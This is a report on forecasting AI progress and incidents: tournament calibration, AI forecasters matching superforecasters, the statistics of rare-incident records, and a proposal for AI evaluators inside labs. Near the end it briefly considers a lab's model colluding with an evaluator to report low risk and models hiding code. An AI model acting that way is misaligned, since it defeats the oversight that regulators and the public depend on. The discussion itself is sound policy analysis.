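Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published scores for its staff's forecasts about AI, so most of the evidence on calibration comes from outsiders. Most of the questions that have resolved are about what AI systems can do, because published test scores usually settle them within a year or two. Only a few are about policy outcomes, and hardly any about incidents. Someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at predicting whether a security team will log a breach.

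### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and specialists in those fields. Some questions covered the next few years and others the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its 2025 assessment of the 38 questions that had settled.

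AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
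| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 using the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters'. But the results were related, because better language models raise scores on all these tests, so the forecasters probably made one mistake about the speed of progress rather than four separate ones.

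By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

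That may be why the two groups' overall scores were nearly identical. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. An organisation that chose its forecasters by overall score would have missed that the experts did better on AI.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

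The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. It would do equally well on rare AI incidents until the first one occurred. Organisers can apply both rules with almost no effort, so they should score them alongside staff forecasts from the start.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the survey's results for 421 forecasters, whom AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI.

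| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
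| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it, so the errors partly offset each other in the combined median.

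Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they were calibrated, about 80% of these ranges should have contained it. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of 684 ranges did, compared with 73% for public opinion and 58% for revenue. The 81% may now be slightly too high, because Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%. A more basic weakness is that the 684 ranges cover only five results. If Cybench scores had risen more slowly, over a hundred ranges would have been judged against a different result.

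Settling these questions took some judgement even though they were about test scores. The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and the OSWorld team changed most of its tasks in July. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI settled the question using its own tests, which had put o3 at 18.7%.

Three members of the AI Futures Project, a research group, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They had agreed to share their names, and colleagues who didn't may have done worse. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his own rank anonymous because he chose the scoring method and resolved the questions. The group studies AI but doesn't build it, and the questions were about other companies, so these ranks don't show how well a developer's staff would forecast their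 own work.

The AI Futures Project has also checked *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group was assessing its own work, but the result is unfavourable to it.

Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that would take a human expert about five hours, succeeding about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that one forecaster's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Forecasters have therefore missed in both directions since 2025, and no fixed correction for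 optimism or pessimism about AI would have worked throughout.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January, but not all of its questions had resolved by early December. Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* copies one of the survey's questions and will resolve using data as of 31 December.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the panel's aim as mapping the full range of views on AI. Many of the questions have horizons of 2030 or 2040, so the panel's track record is still short.

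LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecasts were a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. People had solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems by the time of the survey.

If the panel's organisers settle the question as Yes, the 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81 and the 20% forecast a score of 0.64. But some panellists may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded. Several argued that the earlier dates were almost impossible because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will receive the prize by 2027, but it doesn't affect whether AI can solve the problem.

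Another of the panel's questions is close to being answered. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, with more than seven months left in the year.

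Forecasts of more distant events can't be scored yet, but revisions to them give some evidence about their calibration. If forecasts are calibrated, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two large surveys held a year apart. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have moved in the same direction. However, a change of wording can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, so the agreement between methods is more informative than the size of the revision.

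### Near-term accuracy and estimates of catastrophe

The tournament gave little support for using short-term accuracy to decide whose estimates of catastrophic risk an organisation should trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

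Skill could still matter for judging catastrophic risk despite this result, because accuracy on only 38 settled questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. For example, if the accuracy score had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.16. But a manager can't cite the tournament to justify dismissing the views of the most worried employee or the least worried one.

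Epoch AI similarly found that, in the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

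### Incidents and policy

By far the largest study of calibration, *The knowability of the future*, covers forecasts on many subjects. A team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus over a decade (Blizovsky 2026, *Research from Tel Aviv University*, in Hebrew). According to the preprint's abstract, the forecasts were "overall highly calibrated" across platforms and subjects (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*).

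Probabilities were consistently too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections, which the average does not show. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, also warns that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration.

The type of question may explain why forecasts were too high for technology on public platforms but too low for AI in the tournament. Forecasters in the tournament predicted how high test scores would rise, whereas questions on public platforms are often about whether a company will do something by a certain date, and companies are often late. Technology is also a broad category, so a bias across all of it may not apply to AI incidents.

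No published set of settled AI incident forecasts, by staff or outsiders, seems large enough to test calibration. Public databases of AI incidents record events, so an organiser can use them to estimate a base rate or settle a question, but they contain no probabilities to score. Their counts also rise when journalists give AI incidents more attention.

The closest substitute is four questions in the 2025 survey, each about whether OpenAI would raise one of its risk ratings during the year. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Changes to these ratings are policy outcomes because OpenAI decided the ratings, although it based them on what its models could do.

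| Risk area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.123 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.490 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | None |

The average score on the three settled questions is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to establish miscalibration. If the medians were right and the questions independent, all three ratings would still rise about 12% of the time.

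The forecasters' reasons are more useful than their score. Many doubted that AI could help non-experts create such weapons, and some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks. The persuasion question failed because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. A developer's staff would face the same problem with any question based on an internal rating that managers can redefine.

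There appears to be no comparable set of settled forecasts about AI laws. No such set by staff at AI developers seems to be public for any of the three classes.

### Grantmakers who scored themselves

The best published record of an organisation's own routine forecasts comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research and many other causes that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It asks its grantmakers to attach predictions to their proposals, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Javier Prieto published the results in 2022 in *How accurate are our predictions?* By then, staff had made 2,850 predictions and judged 743 of them true or false.

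Prieto found that staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they were at least 90% confident. Those predictions came true less often than staff expected. The same overconfidence in incident forecasts would mean that when staff give a 95% chance of no incident, incidents happen more than 5% of the time.

The overall Brier score was 0.217. A forecaster who said 68% every time, and was right 68% of the time, would get about the same score without distinguishing good grants from bad ones. Prieto concluded that the score came more from calibration than from discrimination, which had more room for improvement.

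The people who made the predictions usually judged them too. Suppose staff give 100 predictions an 80% chance and only 70 come true. If they give themselves the benefit of the doubt on 10 of the 30 failures, the record will show perfect calibration. The 743 predictions were also not a random sample of those that staff had made. An AI developer could copy the practice with little effort by adding a few probabilities to every project proposal, but should have someone outside the project judge the results.

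### What a clean record can prove

Hundreds of settled predictions are enough to check forecasts of 70% or 80%, but not forecasts of rare incidents. Suppose a company gives each of 300 independent incidents a 1% chance, and none happens. If each incident's real chance is r, the chance that none happens is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the real chance is no higher than about 1%.

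| Questions, none with an incident | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of a clean record if the rate is 1% | If it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% | 54% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 0.01% |

A company that makes one such forecast a year would need 300 years to reach the 300 forecasts in the last row. With 20 independent questions a year, it would need 15 years, and by then its early results would concern models no longer in use.

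In the last row, the company would have expected three incidents and seen none, which suggests that 1% was too high. But the company would know little about how much too high, because it would see no incidents 22% of the time if the real rate were 0.5% and 97% of the time if it were 0.01%. Forecasting 1% when the real rate is 3% is a more dangerous error. The company would need about 260 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that error at the usual 5% significance level.

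Small samples can mislead even when events are common. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes an attempt to measure bias using settled Polymarket contracts. Prices on 160 of them implied that about 60 would pay out, and 50 did. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, and the paper concludes that the sample is too small to establish the bias.

Questions about AI incidents are rarely independent. A flaw in one model can cause incidents in every product that uses it, and a gap in the logs can hide them all. The table shows what happens to the 300 questions if they fall into groups in which either every incident happens or none does.

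| How the 300 questions are related | Independent tests | 95% upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 groups of ten | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 groups of 30 | 10 | 25.9% |

Real questions would usually be less closely linked than this, so the true limit would lie between the first row and the others. An organiser can roughly estimate it by grouping the questions that a single failure would resolve to Yes and counting each group as one question.

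### Pooling records and scoring near misses

Ten developers with 30 questions each could collect 300 results in a year instead of ten. They would have to agree on what counts as an incident and let an outside body settle the questions, because a company with poor logging would otherwise seem the safest. Shared software and similar training methods would still make some incidents happen together.

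A pooled record can also look calibrated when one member is not. Suppose all ten companies forecast 1%, but the real rate is 0.2% at nine of them and 8.2% at the tenth, which averages to 1%. Of the three incidents expected among 300 questions, about two and a half would be at the tenth company. The outside body should therefore give each member its own results as well as the total, even though no single company's results will prove much.

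Near misses provide more data than incidents because they happen more often. Suppose a company forecasts a 20% chance of a near miss on each of 50 independent questions, and ten occur. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 10% to 34%, so after a year or two the company has some evidence of how well calibrated its forecasts are.

The company has learned much less about serious incidents. If one near miss in 20 becomes serious, the risk per question is 1%. But if none of the ten near misses became serious, the true proportion that do could still be as high as 26%, which would put the risk at about 5%. The company could have reached nearly the same limit, 5.8%, without counting near misses, by observing no serious incidents in 50 questions.

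Near misses therefore improve the company's estimate only if it can learn elsewhere how often they become serious. A record pooled across developers is the most likely source. If ten developers together reported 300 near misses, three of which had become serious, each could apply a rate of about 1% to its own count, provided its near misses resembled the others'.

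## AI systems as forecasters inside organisations

Until recently, an organisation that wanted careful forecasts on many questions had to persuade many people to spend time on them. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. A rival system from Preseen put it at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

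Even a small internal market can use $1,000 worth of staff time, and an organiser could buy 125 AI forecasts at $8 each for the same amount. Staff forecasts are therefore worth collecting mainly when staff know something that isn't reflected in the AI forecast.

### Accuracy against the best humans

In 2024, Google researchers compared forecasts from the company's PaLM 2 model with those of employees who bet on Gleangen, Google's internal prediction market. The model performed poorly, apparently because it tended to predict that most events would not happen.

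Models have improved greatly since then. The main public comparison is ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scores AI systems against superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. In June 2026 Abaluck used ForecastBench data to place the best models level with the median member of the public and below superforecasters.

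That ranking is now out of date. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from forecasting platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

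The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so FRI has to adjust statistically for differences between those questions and the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these forecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. The objection is reasonable, but Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

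To avoid using questions whose answers are already known, Metaculus gives the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
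| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest of about fifty questions, and Preseen's system came third. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running. By November, Alexander had concluded that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose chatbots were about six months behind the specialised systems.

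A company can't assume the same accuracy on its own incidents. Tournament questions are mostly about public events, and many have a market price the AI can look up. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had reliably beaten the market prices they were shown, and neither had the superforecaster median. Good Judgment points to an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. No outside market has a price for whether one developer's security team will log a breach in June.

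Companies should be careful with a vendor's tests on past events. *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that these tests are prone to error because information about the outcome can leak into the research.

### What staff can add

De Neufville says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. Inside a company, a system like this could make forecasts about hundreds of bills, rival releases and published safety tests that no employee has time to follow.

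An AI system could also repeat the forecasts often, although there is less evidence that it would update them well. Metaculus's regular bot tournaments do not require updating (Metaculus, 2026). In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that models absorbed new information more slowly than markets as the outcome approached, but the models they tested are now more than a year old.

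De Neufville also thinks models lack the tacit knowledge people get from experience, though he now believes this matters less than he once thought. It probably matters more inside a company than in a public tournament. An engineer may suspect that the incident log is incomplete, or that a colleague marked a safety test too generously, without writing either suspicion down, so a model could miss these doubts even if it read every document in the company.

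An organiser can open a market at the machine's forecast so that staff are paid only for what they add to it. Suppose the machine uses public evidence to estimate a 3% chance of an incident. In a market with a logarithmic market maker and b = 100 that opens at 50%, the first employee to look up that evidence and move the price to 3% can expect to earn $55.8. If the market opens at 3%, that employee earns nothing for repeating the machine's forecast, but a colleague who has seen a failed test and believes the chance is 15% can expect to earn $12.9.

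When polling staff, the organiser should collect their estimates before showing them the AI system's forecast. Otherwise, people who have doubts may drop them in favour of a number backed by 212 sources. The organiser can then ask anyone who disagrees with the forecast what they think the system has missed.

### Machine traders in an empty market

Many internal markets fail because nobody trades in them. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI will make forecasting so cheap that hundreds of agents could bet on every question, however obscure. According to the blog, one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, but he did not expect to repeat this because the AI had already taken the easy profits. Even if true, this shows only that an AI can profit in busy public markets. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI traders in a small market inside a company.

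An AI system that trades in the market could remove what staff know from the price. Suppose the engineer with the failed test spends $13.20 to raise the price from 3% to 15%. If the system has only public evidence, it will estimate a probability far below 15% and buy No contracts until the price is back at 3%. A manager who checks the next morning will see no warning.

Limiting the machine's stake would help. Pushing the price from 15% back to 3% costs $161, so a machine with $20 could lower it only to 12.3%. If someone has pushed a price down from 10% to 5% before a release, the machine could restore it for $5.41. For rare events, a small limit thus lets the machine correct a price that is falsely low but keeps it from cancelling a warning. It could still cause a false alarm, because $20 of Yes contracts would raise a price of 5% to 22%.

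### Why a hundred copies are not a hundred opinions

Running one model a hundred times averages out the random differences between its answers, but every copy has the same training and tends to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, a hundred copies are worth 1.1 independent forecasters, by the formula used earlier for colleagues who sit together. Five different systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would be worth 1.7.

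Forecasting systems with different names may produce similar forecasts, because many rely on the same few underlying models. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used GPT-5 for some of its research, and Metaculus's own best entry ran on GPT-5.1. The maker of the highest-placed open-source bot included Grok, xAI's model, because its answers correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

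In the spring, Metaculus also tested how many bots to combine. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear gain from adding more. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Much of that decline probably came from adding weaker bots, so an organiser would do better to combine a few strong systems that work differently.

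A machine forecast may also duplicate a market price. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on 512 Polymarket questions and rewarded them for matching the market's prices. Averaging such a model's forecast with the market price mostly counts the market price twice. Staff forecasts can similarly lose their independence if all twenty employees ask the same chatbot before answering.

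### Conditional and other unusual questions

In November 2026 Alexander set out three open problems for AI forecasters, based on conversations with people at FRI.

One open question is whether AI systems can make good conditional forecasts. Conditional markets refund bets when the condition isn't met, which discourages traders. AI systems don't have this problem, so they can answer questions that markets struggle with. But when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. FRI is preparing a new test.

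Another open question is whether an AI can estimate the effect of a decision. A conditional forecast can be correct without doing so, because it may only reflect the circumstances in which people make that decision. At $8 a forecast, an AI could work through all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors for about $8,200. At least one company already does something similar, but no studies have tested how well it works. FRI plans to study causal forecasting with the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes. The results will apply outside the game only if the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in the real world.

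The remaining problem is forecasting AI itself. Alexander reports that top humans and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI has since done so. Some of the experts doubt that AI is a special case.

There is also little evidence on how well AI systems forecast unusual policy outcomes. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander was reluctant to accept either number, partly because the question was so unlike the ones the systems had forecast well. He admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they challenged his views.

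### Abaluck's proposal for evaluators inside AI labs

Abaluck would give AI forecasters access to the labs' own evidence. Many existing proposals require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous capability, but by then it may be too late. Abaluck's alternative would work as follows:

1. A government agency, or an outside body it hires, builds several forecasting models, called evaluators, from different frontier models.
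2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab.
3. Each one separately forecasts the chance of specified dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carries on as planned.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the forecasts. If the result passes a threshold, the lab pauses frontier development and people carry out a thorough audit.
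5. The lab can resume when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a set period.

Abaluck's sample question about a biological disaster applies only if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.

The evaluators would have to show that they can accurately forecast frequent events, such as release dates and changes in company valuations, before the forecasts could trigger anything. Some test questions would be more directly related to the danger, such as how much a new model can speed up the training of another. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small network run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. The evaluators would have to forecast more accurately than superforecasters and prediction markets on such questions. Until then, superforecasters would supplement them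 with less frequent forecasts.

Abaluck also suggests that labs run internal markets and give employees money they must use to trade. This could bring in people who would otherwise stay out, and the evaluators could consider the prices. But forcing people to trade could distort the price when the event is rare. With b = 100 and a price of 5%, an employee with no opinion who puts $50 on Yes would raise the price to 42%, while $50 on No would lower it only to 3%. A lab could reduce the problem by letting staff choose among many questions and counting "I agree with the price" as a trade.

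### Objections to the proposal

Labs would worry about exposing their secrets, especially if an evaluator ran on a competitor's model. Abaluck proposes running evaluators in secure environments with no outbound network access, and releasing only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. But even a probability alone can reveal a secret, as can the price in an internal market.

A lab might also hide evidence to avoid a pause. To deter this, Abaluck would rely on audits and on penalties ranging from fines to criminal charges. These might stop a lab from deleting files, but they can't make researchers write down their worries. Staff may also write less candidly if they know that an evaluator reads their notes, so confidential staff polls would still be useful.

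The models themselves could collude, for example if a lab's model persuaded an evaluator to report a low risk. Abaluck would use evaluators from different sources, keep their identities secret from the labs and respond harshly to any sign of communication. Using different evaluators would also make shared errors less likely, but only a few developers make models good enough for the job. Abaluck accepts that it is probably impossible to completely stop models from hiding code, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts.

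Abaluck suggests that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the choice of threshold to later work. The time period matters because a steady risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% over a year. The rule for combining risks also matters. Abaluck mentions using the largest single risk, but under that rule four independent risks of 4% each would stay below a 5% threshold, even though the chance of at least one disaster is 15%.

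The pause also makes the forecasts harder to check, because nobody learns what would have happened if the lab had continued. An evaluator that exaggerates could halt development repeatedly without being proved wrong.

The most serious objection is that AI systems' accuracy on these questions is untested. The evidence that they match superforecasters comes from ordinary questions, whereas Abaluck's questions are conditional, concern AI progress and ask about very rare events. The first two features are known weak points for AI forecasters. As for rare events, no realistic number of years without one could verify a forecast of 0.1%.

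Abaluck thinks labs could pilot the idea, although only outside regulation would be enough in the end. A lab could start with frequent events and collect three forecasts for each: one from an AI with public evidence, one from the same AI with access to internal documents, and one from staff. Once enough questions had settled, the gap in accuracy between the two AI forecasts would show how much the documents helped. If combining the staff forecast with the better-informed AI's forecast improved accuracy further, staff probably knew something that nobody had written down.
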